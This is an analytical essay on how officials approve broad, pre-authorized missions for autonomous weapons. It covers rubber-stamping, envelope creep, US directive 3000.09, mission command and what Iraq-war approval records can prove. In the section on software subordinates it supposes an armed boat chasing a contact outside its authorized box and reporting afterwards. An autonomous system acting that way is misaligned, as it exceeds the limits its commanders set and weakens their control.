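# Rubber-stamping and envelope creep in the approval of broad, pre-authorized military missions

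## What a mission envelope is and how it is approved

A mission envelope is the set of limits within which a military force may act without asking for further approval. It fixes the area, the period, the classes of target that may be attacked, the force that may be used and the risk to civilians that commanders accept. The approving official is the commander or civilian whose consent puts the envelope into effect. This consent is called pre-authorization because the official gives it before anyone knows which targets will turn up. Ship captains sailed under roughly this kind of order long before radio.

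The usual reason for approving a mission envelope in advance is speed. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile. Unmanned weapons can find and attack targets faster than an official can consider them one by one, sometimes in waters where jamming has cut the link to headquarters. An official who cannot judge each attack can still judge the mission as a whole. It is less clear whether officials really exercise judgment when they sign, and whether they keep doing so when nearly the same request comes back every few days.

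In a fictional case, a naval task group has a squadron of armed unmanned boats, and its staff asks the fleet commander to let the boats engage one class of vessel, a type of fast missile craft. The boats would operate for 72 hours inside a box measuring 60 nautical miles by 40 (about 8,200 square kilometres), with at most four engagements. After launch, they search, classify and attack on their own. The commander knows what class of vessel they will attack, but not which vessel, where in the box, or when in the 72 hours. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of any autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

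| Dimension | The boats' envelope | A wider version |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A fixed box, 60 by 40 nautical miles | A larger box, or one that moves with the task group |
| Period | 72 hours | A week, or "until further notice" |
| Target classes | One type of fast missile craft | Any armed small craft |
| Force | One type of missile, at most four engagements | A heavier weapon, or no cap |
| Accepted civilian risk | No attack if another vessel is within one nautical mile of the target | Half a mile |

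Commanders often express civilian risk as a casualty threshold, an expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval.

The effects of widening these dimensions multiply. Suppose that 100 civilian vessels pass through the box in 72 hours and that the boats' software mistakes one in 200 of them for the missile craft. The expected number of mistakes, before any other safeguard, is 100 × 1/200, or 0.5. If the period is doubled, 200 vessels pass. If the class is also broadened to armed small craft in general, which look more like fishing boats, the error rate might rise to one in 50. The expected number of mistakes is then 200 × 1/50, or 4. Each change looks small in writing, but together they increase the expected number of mistakes eightfold. The cap of four engagements limits the harm but doesn't reduce the chance of a first mistake.

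### Two ways for approval to fail

An approver rubber-stamps a request if she would have approved it even if it were defective. Suppose the staff had mistakenly drawn the box across a ferry route. If the fleet commander would have signed that version too, she rubber-stamped the request, even if the box she actually signed was clear of ferries. Neither a good outcome nor a long meeting proves that anyone exercised judgment.

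Envelope creep is the widening of an envelope over successive approvals without evidence that justifies the total change. It is not creep when a commander enlarges the box because surveillance shows that the enemy has moved east, since that evidence justifies the whole change.

Rubber-stamping and envelope creep can each happen without the other. The fleet commander might sign the same 72-hour envelope ten times in a row without reading it, and its limits would never widen. But if the fishing season opened during the seventh period and civilian traffic tripled, an envelope that was sound in the first week would no longer be sound, and nobody would have noticed.

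An approver might also read every page, ask good questions and get good answers, and still let the envelope grow. The boats lose a contact at the eastern edge, so the staff asks for five more miles. The next week a storm costs the boats a day, so the staff asks for 96 hours. Each request is sensible compared with the one before it, but nobody compares the tenth envelope with the first. Closer reading would cure rubber-stamping but might do nothing about envelope creep, because the defect is not in any single document.

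### Envelopes already in use

This kind of advance approval predates autonomous boats. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom troops may use force. American forces work under standing rules, which deal largely with self-defence and apply until someone with the authority changes them. For a particular mission, a commander can ask for supplemental measures, which add permissions or restrictions. Senior authorities can also approve attacks on a class of targets without having seen any of them, by declaring an enemy force hostile. Units may then attack members of that force once they have identified them, without waiting for a hostile act.

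Air defence goes further, because its crews have less time. Under doctrine that the U.S. Air Force publishes, the area air defense commander sets conditions and limits, according to the threat and the complexity of the engagements, within which subordinate control centres can use his authority. One of his tools is the weapons control status, and he may delegate the power to set it down to the tactical level. There are three statuses:

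- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- Weapons tight: units may fire only at aircraft that they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: units may fire at any aircraft that they have not identified as friendly.

Moving from weapons tight to weapons free reverses the burden of identification. Units that had to hold fire on unidentified aircraft may now engage them, so a commander who changes one word in an order makes every unidentified aircraft in the area a target.

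The U.S. Army manual on air and missile defence covers positive and procedural control. Under positive control, someone watches the tracks as they develop and directs the engagement. Under procedural control, units follow arrangements made beforehand, such as corridors, altitudes and times. Boats that have lost their radio link are under procedural control only, so the fleet commander can rely only on the quality of the envelope.

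Some air-defence systems can also fire by themselves. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, cites the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot as having modes with varying autonomy. In the most automatic modes the crew sets criteria for a threatening track, and the system engages tracks that meet them unless an operator intervenes. These systems are the best precedent for the boats, but an imperfect one, because they mostly defend a place against things flying towards it, for minutes at a time, with a crew at the console, while the boats would search for vessels over three days.

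### One approval, from request to renewal

Procedures vary between countries and commands, so the fictional boats serve here as an example of the general pattern. The requester is the staff or unit that drafts the envelope and asks for approval, in this case the task group's operations staff. Its officers write down the purpose, the box, the period, the target class and the limits on force. Intelligence officers add an estimate of enemy craft and civilian traffic, perhaps with the help of a decision-support system (software that recommends targets, options or assessments to a person who decides). The task group settles much of the envelope before sending it to the fleet commander, who will see one box and not the three others that the staff considered and dropped.

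At fleet headquarters, other staff officers check that the box does not overlap with friendly patrols. A legal adviser checks the request against the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, which obliges forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Judging proportionality means comparing the civilian harm and military advantage expected from an attack, which is awkward when the approval comes before there is any attack to assess. The lawyer can only ask whether the limits are tight enough that any attack inside them would probably be lawful.

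The fleet commander can then approve the request, reject it, send it back for more information, or approve it with changes. The refusal rate is the share of requests that an approving official rejects, and changes should be counted separately. A commander who cuts the period from 72 hours to 48 has exercised judgment, but this does not raise her refusal rate. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the casualty threshold for her level, she cannot decide the request herself and forwards it with a recommendation.

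Next, someone has to turn the envelope's words into settings. The box and the time limit are easy to set. "One class of vessel" is harder, because it has to become a classifier and a score above which the boat treats a contact as a match. If engineers set that score at 90 per cent when the commander had imagined 99, more vessels will count as matches than she expected, even though the written envelope hasn't changed. She may never see the number. The cap of four is also hard to implement, because boats that share a count need a working link. Without one, two boats could each fire the fourth shot. A careful staff would instead give each of four boats a single engagement.

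The authority lapses at hour 72, and the boats must stop even if they have not used all four engagements. This expiry is valuable because the permission ends if nobody acts.

Renewal is the approval of an envelope that continues or replaces an expiring one. A staff short of time will start from the last document. It should also have a record, which it lacked the first time, of what the boats attacked, what they passed over and how much civilian traffic they met. A renewal that ignores this record rests on the same guess as the original approval. At renewal, delay halts a mission that is under way instead of keeping one from starting, and the commander's staff will tell her so.

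Written procedure can add to this pressure. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, summarizes a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone equipment. The memorandum instructs approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk and to use relevant earlier approvals to speed up comparable decisions. An official who denies a request must document the rationale and submit it to a joint task force. The summary mentions no such duty for an official who approves one. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the office of the Secretary. The memorandum does not change the rules for operational use, so it is not a procedure for approving missions. It has a reasonable purpose, since slow paperwork can leave a base undefended, and it encourages approvals that expire. But it makes refusing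 a request more work than approving it, and a similar rule for mission envelopes would push officials towards approval.

### Where policy stands

The main American policy on weapons like the boats is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, the weapon can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 revision clarified that a particular flotilla is a specific target group, but a general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, is not. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text. The fictional boats are autonomous weapons under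 the directive because the fleet commander has chosen a type of craft rather than a particular flotilla.

Under that classification, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that the targets are objects and not people. Another, added in 2023, covers operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, and Scharre points out that it lacks the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. Boats that hunt missile craft across a box seem to fall outside both exemptions. If the task group described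 their job as protecting its own unmanned vessels, and kept an operator able to intervene, it would be less clear that they fell outside the second.

The 2023 text also requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or obtain further operator input. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field weapons unbounded in time and geography. That is right, but the directive sets no maximum, so a commander could intend a timeframe of a month and an area covering an entire sea. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its target sets or operating environments differ substantially from those already approved, which guards against one kind of widening. But this review concerns the weapon, so a commander can use an unmodified weapon in successively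 larger envelopes without a new review, as long as each stays within the scope of the original one.

The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" in the adoption of AI, and it also holds commanders at every level accountable for the lawful use of AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace and asked whether the department had analysed how quick changes might raise the risk of friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version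 by early December. It may have issued one without announcing it, though the latest public version is still the one from January 2023.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting publication without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV and based on Bloomberg's review of the document, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the publication does not supply.

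A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly conflict with the chapter, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter concerns future ones. A commander who signs an envelope on Monday has, in a sense, been in the loop for an attack on Wednesday, but the official did not say whether such prior approval is enough.

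On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command for such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that a new unified command must be authorized by statute, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create the command under existing law, and that only its special budget and acquisition powers may need legislation. The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers building and sustaining unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, but not who would approve their missions.

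International rules are further off. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Members gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia did not, and delegates settled on "develop" after some objected to "negotiate."

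States disagree about what people must do, as well as about legal force. At the experts' session in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control," across a weapon's whole life cycle. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) records that the American delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" in its place. The United States argues that no single threshold suits every weapon, since a counter-drone gun under attack may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. A fleet commander who studied the box, the traffic and the target class before signing an envelope could meet the American standard through that work alone, but under a standard of control it would also matter what she could still do once the boats had left.

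## Whether judgment can be exercised in advance

A standard of good-faith judgment helps the fleet commander only if she can exercise judgment before she knows what the boats will find. Armies have long assumed that commanders can do this when their subordinates are people. Prussian officers developed the practice about 150 years ago as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. Its modern form is mission command, in which a commander states a purpose and limits and leaves the method to subordinates. NATO has made this its overarching command philosophy.

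### Mission command between people

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the doctrine of several Western militaries. The U.S. Army's version has seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Australia's 2024 doctrine has the same seven and adds verification.

Australian doctrine defines commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state" and treats mission command as impossible without it. Mission orders convey that intent and specify what subordinates must achieve, but not how. Control measures are the limits that come with an order, such as boundaries between units or areas where nobody may fire. Disciplined initiative is a duty as well as a freedom. When the plan stops working, subordinates must look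 for another way to achieve the same end within those limits. Risk acceptance means that the commander compares the risks of acting with the risks of doing nothing and answers for the choice.

Suppose the fleet commander had a crewed patrol ship instead of the boats. She might tell its captain to keep missile craft out of range of the task group until Thursday, to stay inside the box, and to hold fire if another vessel is within a mile of the target. Although this order is broad, in giving it she has decided that the threat justifies a fight, that the box is clear enough of civilians, and that she would rather miss a missile craft than sink a ferry. She has also decided that the captain should identify the targets, because he will see them and she won't. Doctrine can treat a broad order as an exercise of judgment because the commander chooses which decisions to make herself and who should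 make the others, and she remains accountable for the result.

But the order works only because the captain will use his own judgment at the scene. He has to be competent, and he has to understand the mission as she does, which she can test by having him brief it back to her in his own words before he sails. He also has to stop or call her when the situation no longer fits the order. If he finds a missile craft adrift with its crew climbing into rafts, he will hold fire, even though the order doesn't mention rafts.

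A mission envelope may contain only control measures, such as the box, the 72 hours and the cap of four engagements. If the staff leaves out the mission's purpose, nobody downstream can tell when the mission has stopped serving it.

### When the subordinate is software

Robert Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army in 2020, asked which of the American principles could apply to armed robots. He thought that competence and risk acceptance could, that mutual trust could not, and that the other four could in part. Hepworth and colleagues answer yes for those four, with qualifications for shared understanding and initiative. Their grounds are thin, because they reason from a fictional story about a robotic vehicle and not from a trial. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that the machine's understanding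 is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined," so it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a commander and a machine share it.

Competence is the easiest condition for software to meet. Engineers can test the boats' classifier against thousands of recorded contacts, which no navy could do with a captain. But the results hold only for conditions like those in the test. A classifier that did well off one coast may do badly off another where fishermen build their boats differently. Boats running the same software also share its errors, so four of them might all mistake the same trawler for a missile craft, which four captains probably would not do.

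A briefing back is harder to reproduce. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the vehicle confirms its mission, route and main constraints before it leaves, which shows that the order has loaded correctly. When a captain briefs back, the commander also listens for misunderstandings, such as a remark revealing that he thinks patrol boats count as missile craft. Software that reads back "one class of vessel" gives her no such clue, because the words on the screen don't show how the classifier will behave. She would learn more if the staff played the vehicles fifty recorded contacts, including some difficult ones, and showed her which contacts the vehicles would have attacked.

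The story also shows why halting matters. A commander orders the vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital by a partly concealed route. If a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to message the commander, but the message fails and it takes the detour anyway. The commander gets the news partway through and approves.

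Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. For an ambulance they are probably right, since waiting under the trees could kill the patient. But the commander approved a detour that was already under way, so refusing would have achieved little. An armed boat programmed to act the same way might follow a contact half a mile outside its box, on the grounds that the mission's purpose justified it, and report the attack afterwards. Losing the link ought to narrow what an armed machine may do. Engineers can program that, but only if someone thinks of it beforehand. The commander in the story never said what the vehicle should do if its message did not get through.

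Software can therefore halt when it meets a condition that somebody has written down, such as reaching the edge of a box, reaching hour 72 or having its confidence score fall below a set level. The condition can also be broader, such as the boats meeting twice the civilian traffic that the staff forecast. The captain needed no such trigger for his decision about the rafts, because he knew what the order was for.

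### The case for judging early

Supporters of early judgment start from the weaknesses of the alternative, "meaningful human control," a phrase that dominated the debate on autonomous weapons for years. It usually implies that a person watches a system and can step in. An enemy can jam the communications link this requires and tries to leave the person too little time to act. Hepworth and colleagues would replace the phrase with "meaningful human command," under which a person sets the intent and the bounds and the machine acts within them.

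The phrase comes from *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) by Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. The paper proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. The control directive would do the same for periods when a commander cannot supervise a machine because it acts too fast, or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention.

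Most of the value comes from the preparation. The commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast engagements until a person could reason about each step, and speed up long patrols so the few important moments came close together. The commander would use these sessions to settle the decision options and the conditions that trigger them. The finished directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it works, the missions and limits the commander authorizes, the risks she accepts, who is responsible for each function, and what the machine must record. Devitt adds that planners must also consider inaction. For example, an autonomous vessel might pass a stranded ship, and someone has to decide beforehand whether it should help even though doing so would reveal its position.

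Devitt also sets a test for whether a directive counts as a real decision. Courts and doctors give more weight to a care directive when the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with experts, and less when there was only one conversation. Misleading information can invalidate the directive altogether. By the same reasoning, a commander who saw only the facts that suited her staff's agenda did not really decide. This test is stricter than requiring a signature, and the fleet commander might fail it because she sees one box and not the three that the staff dropped.

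The medical comparison also supplies the best evidence against the idea, as Devitt points out. Care directives have helped in some settings, including with dementia patients and with elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. But she cites ample evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and planning conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that machines, unlike patients, won't change their minds and can be limited to functions people can plan for. This is fair for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, one of her less controversial examples, but less convincing for a three-day mission among fishing boats. A care directive also guides relatives and doctors at the bedside who can interpret it, while a boat without a link has nobody to do so.

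Devitt's directives also fit poorly with mission command. She expects orders to machines to be much more detailed than orders to people, who can interpret them. Planners would have to work out many more options and decision paths in advance. Yet she also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly brought disaster on the British force. Mission command grew out of the recognition that such plans break down. An advance control directive is described in the vocabulary of mission command but is closer to the detailed plan, and its quality depends on how much the planners foresaw.

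Even so, late approval may be worse. An operator may have ten seconds to confirm a contact that software has labelled hostile, with only the label and a score to go on. If he confirms, he is only signing off on the machine's judgment. Devitt calls such a person a "cooked apple", meaning someone of sound mind who has lost the awareness and freedom that responsibility requires because the system leaves him so small a role. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that some governments have raised a related worry at the United Nations talks. A state could have a person rubber-stamp targets that a machine proposes, and then claim that the weapon was not autonomous.

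This objection applies to an operator who has only a label, but not to one with a clear camera picture, who may need just three seconds to notice a fishing net. It also doesn't prove that earlier approval is better. The fleet commander relies on the machine too when she accepts its tested error rate, and automation bias (relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants) can also affect her. But she does have time to ask how the engineers got the figure.

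A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Department of War to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement process. CNA (2018), an American non-profit research organisation, drew on recent US operations to recommend that the international talks concentrate more on preventing mistaken attacks and less on process requirements such as human control. Counting mistakes is a sensible way to choose between early and late approval, but it doesn't reliably show whether anyone exercised judgment, because a careless approver can avoid mistakes by luck for a long time.

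Judgment in targeting is already spread over many people and stages. Merel Ekelhof, who studies the law and practice of military targeting, pointed out in 2017 that people use "target selection" to mean both recognizing a target and the long deliberation by which a headquarters plans and develops one. She and others have since urged people debating autonomous weapons to look at how targeting staffs actually work.

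In Sari's account of NATO doctrine, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves whole sets of targets before staffs develop any individual one. Analysts then build a folder on each candidate, other staff check the quality of the intelligence, and a validation review assesses whether the target is lawful. The joint force commander approves a prioritized list. A crew sets out only after this approval, and before firing it must make a positive identification, which means establishing with reasonable certainty that the object in front of it is the valid target. Ekelhof has observed, however, that a formal positive identification may rest on a single intelligence source that reveals nothing about whether the object is a lawful target.

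So some of the judgment happens before anyone fires. However, the NATO process is only a partial precedent for the boats. Approving "one type of fast missile craft" resembles the Council's approval of a target set. Between that decision and the shot, NATO's planned strikes have a folder, a review and a listing for each target, but the boats' envelope has none of these because no individual target exists yet. NATO's procedure for unexpected targets compresses the stages, but a commander with authority to approve engagements still considers the particular target.

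### What nobody can verify before launch

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, makes the most careful argument that some of the judgment has to come later. He starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Sari treats the rule as customary law, which binds states regardless. He divides verification into four parts:

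- Information gathering: collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
- Reliability assessment: deciding how far to trust that evidence.
- Legal characterization: deciding whether such a thing is a military objective.
- Individuation: confirming that the thing about to come under attack is the one that the other steps concerned.

The fleet commander can settle the legal status of the target class before launch, because an enemy missile craft is a military objective wherever it turns up. She can also gather some information in advance and set the level of certainty that the boats must reach. But she cannot identify a particular target, because there is no contact yet to confirm. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty at activation and that it continues until someone or something has identified the actual target.

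He finds support in the cases and the military manuals. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The judges required civilian and military targets to be distinguished case by case. Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list is not enough, because the intelligence has to stay current until the attack. If approval of a named target can become outdated, approval of a whole class of targets can too.

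The same reasoning applies to proportionality. Expected civilian harm and military advantage both depend on the target, its location and its surroundings, so Sari thinks the final assessment must also wait until the weapon has selected a target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, holds that legal assessments belong to people, who must therefore make them at activation, for every strike that might occur anywhere in the area and at any time in the period. So it wants tight limits on targets, duration and area. Sari replies that this requires people to classify objects they haven't encountered. He argues that the position, taken seriously, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which neither the Red Cross nor most states believe. He would drop the claim that only people may carry out the assessments. A machine may perform any part of verification, he says, if it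 can meet the standard that the law requires of people.

Sari's argument only partly supports critics of pre-authorization. He shows that the commander's approval cannot be the whole of the judgment, but he would let software make the rest of it. The Red Cross's limits remain useful even if his legal criticism is right, because a smaller area and a shorter period leave less for the software to decide.

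How much judgment the machine has to supply depends on how it recognizes a target. Sari compares two arrangements based on Israeli weapons. One resembles the Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area and dives onto hostile radars. It identifies its target by the radar emission, the feature that defines the class, and aborts if the radar switches off. The other builds on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that learns from images what a type of target looks like. In Sari's extended version, the weapon searches an area for several types, ranks what it finds and tracks its choice until impact. It uses learned visual features as a substitute for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how well the two match. Boats that home in on a radar that only missile craft carry would be close to the Harpy. If they identified targets by hull shape instead, they would be closer to the SPICE-250,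 and the same signed envelope would leave far more of the judgment to them.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that a person should make the lethal decision at the scene. In August 2009 he was leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to engage, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

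The case is awkward for Ramos's conclusion because a trained officer was on the spot, had several sources of information that agreed, and still got it wrong. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome. His story shows that agreement between sources is weak protection when they share a mistake, which is equally true of four boats with one classifier. It also shows that even when a person at the scene fails, there is someone who knows he made the decision and says so. It doesn't show that people make fewer errors than machines. Ramos limits his claim to close combat on land and accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, including the open ocean.

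### What the fleet commander can know

The fleet commander can find out before she signs whether the boats' box counts as open ocean. It is part of the sea, but in the worked example it contains 100 civilian vessels over 72 hours, some of them fishing boats. The facts that matter to an attack divide roughly as follows.

| Question | What she can know at approval | What only appears at engagement |
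|---|---|---|
| Is it a lawful target? | The class is a military objective | Whether this craft has surrendered or its crew is abandoning it |
| Is it the right type? | How often the classifier erred in tests | What this contact is |
| Who else is there? | Ferry timetables and past traffic | Which vessels are nearby now |
| What would the attack achieve? | The threat that the class poses to the task group | Whether this craft is approaching, leaving or disabled |
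| Does the mission still make sense? | The plan on the first day | Whether the task group has moved or a ceasefire has begun |

The entries for approval are substantial. A commander who checks them, asks where the error rate came from and shrinks the box to avoid a ferry route has exercised judgment in any ordinary sense. But she is judging a policy for attacks that may happen, and whether any particular attack is right depends on the entries for engagement.

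Even with the same classifier and settings, the share of matches that are correct depends on how many real missile craft enter the box, which is unknown when the mission is approved. In the worked example, the boats' software makes 0.5 false matches on average over the 72 hours. Suppose it also recognizes nine out of ten real missile craft. If two such craft enter the box, the boats will make 1.8 correct matches on average, and about 78 per cent of all matches will be right (1.8 out of 2.3). If the intelligence overstated the threat and a single craft enters on only half of such missions, correct matches fall to 0.45 on average, and fewer than half of all matches will be right. If no craft enters, every match will be wrong.

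Norway's military manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. On these figures, whether the boats meet the Norwegian standard depends on how many missile craft the enemy sends, which the fleet commander can only estimate. She can handle this in advance by asking her staff how the boats would perform if the estimate were wrong, because she cannot judge from the error rate alone.

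Sari sees three ways a weapon could handle proportionality once it has picked a target. It can refer the decision to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever civilians might be at risk. He doubts that current software can make the assessment. Breaking off is the most reliable choice when there is no link, and the boats' rule against attacking when another vessel is within a mile is an example of it. But the rule protects only vessels near the target, on the assumption that the target is a missile craft. If the classifier mistakes a fishing boat for a missile craft and no other vessel is within a mile, the rule does not prevent the attack.

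Referring the decision to a person would close much of that gap whenever the link is working. Sari's reading of "everything feasible" supports this. On that reading, if people can verify a target more reliably than the machine, the law requires their involvement, other things being equal, unless the delay would be too great a military disadvantage. There might not be time to involve a person when a contact is minutes from launching missiles, but there would be when a boat has followed a contact for an hour at a steady eight knots. The fleet commander could therefore approve the 72 hours in advance and still require the boats to send a picture to an operator before firing whenever they have a connection and time to wait. If she leaves that condition out of the envelope because the boats might lose their link, she also gives up human verification while the link is working.

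## What approval rates and review times show

It is easy to measure how often a human approver refuses and how long each review takes. Critics have inferred a good deal from both figures. The best-known military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Fifty requests and no refusals

In the 2003 Iraq war, American air commanders could approve most strikes themselves, but above a certain casualty threshold they needed the consent of Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary. The earliest account, *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, New York Times, 20 July 2003), puts the threshold at more than 30 expected civilian deaths. It draws on a briefing by Lt. Gen. T. Michael Moseley, the allied air commander. Commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold, and all were approved.

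The threshold was 30 expected civilian deaths, though some later accounts give it as 50. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reproduces a question from Senator John Kerry that cites the Times of that date and refers to strikes expected to kill "50 or more" civilians. This seems to be a mix-up, because in Gordon's article 50 is the number of strikes and 30 is the number of deaths. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, Marc Garlasco, who recommended such strikes at the Pentagon, recalls that 29 expected deaths were "not a problem" but that 30 meant going to Rumsfeld or President Bush. The only real disagreement is whether a strike expected to kill exactly 30 people needed approval.

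The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted in Business Insider, concluded that approval from above was "pretty much pro forma," but there is some evidence against this. A senior official at U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, gave Human Rights Watch a different count for *Off Target* (2003). The command listed 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates, briefed them "all the way to Bush," and hit twenty. The official did not explain what happened to the other four to eight. If Bush or Rumsfeld rejected them, the refusal rate was between 17 and 29 per cent. But the staff may have withdrawn them, or the course of the war may have made them irrelevant. Moseley's fifty may also include targets that emerged during the fighting and never appeared on the list.

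### What a run of approvals can prove

Suppose Moseley's count is right and there were exactly fifty requests. If Rumsfeld had refused each one with the same probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of no refusals would be (1 − *r*)^50. That chance is about half of one per cent if *r* is 10 per cent, and 5 per cent if *r* is about 5.8 per cent. Fifty approvals out of fifty therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a refusal rate above about 5.8 per cent. By an approximation called the rule of three, the upper 95 per cent limit on an event's rate after *n* trials without it is roughly 3/*n*. An official would have to approve about 300 requests in a row to bring that limit down to 1 per cent.

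A careful official could easily have a refusal rate below 5.8 per cent. Suppose 2 per cent of requests are bad, and the official refuses 80 per cent of those but also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the good ones. Correct refusals make up 1.6 per cent of all requests and mistaken refusals another 0.98 per cent, so the official approves 97.4 per cent. The chance of approving fifty in a row is 0.974^50, or about 27 per cent.

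| Official | Approval rate | Chance of fifty approvals in a row | Bad requests approved, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, as above | 97.4% | 27% | 4 |
| Refuses the same share at random | 97.4% | 27% | 19 |
| Signs everything | 100% | 100% | 20 |

An official who signs everything is about 3.7 times as likely as the careful one to produce a record like Rumsfeld's. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the record raises the chance of rubber-stamping to about 79 per cent. That justifies asking to see the requests, but it is well short of proof. A few refusals would not have been strong evidence of careful review, because an official who refuses at random, at the same rate as the careful one, lets through nearly five times as many bad requests.

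These figures also depend on the assumption that 2 per cent of requests are bad. If a fifth were bad, the same careful official would approve about 83 per cent, and would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of approving fifty in a row. Rumsfeld's record would then be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows the true share of bad requests, and a refusal rate is hard to interpret without it.

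### The requesters' reply

Officers who prepare requests say that few are refused because they remove the bad ones first. The Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners had more than 11,000 aim points when they began to review strikes with high casualty estimates. "Many were thrown out, many were mitigated," the official said. The planners used a computer model to find the weapon, fuse, angle and time of day that would harm the fewest civilians. If they moved a strike from noon to midnight, Rumsfeld would receive a better request, and his refusal rate would not reflect that work.

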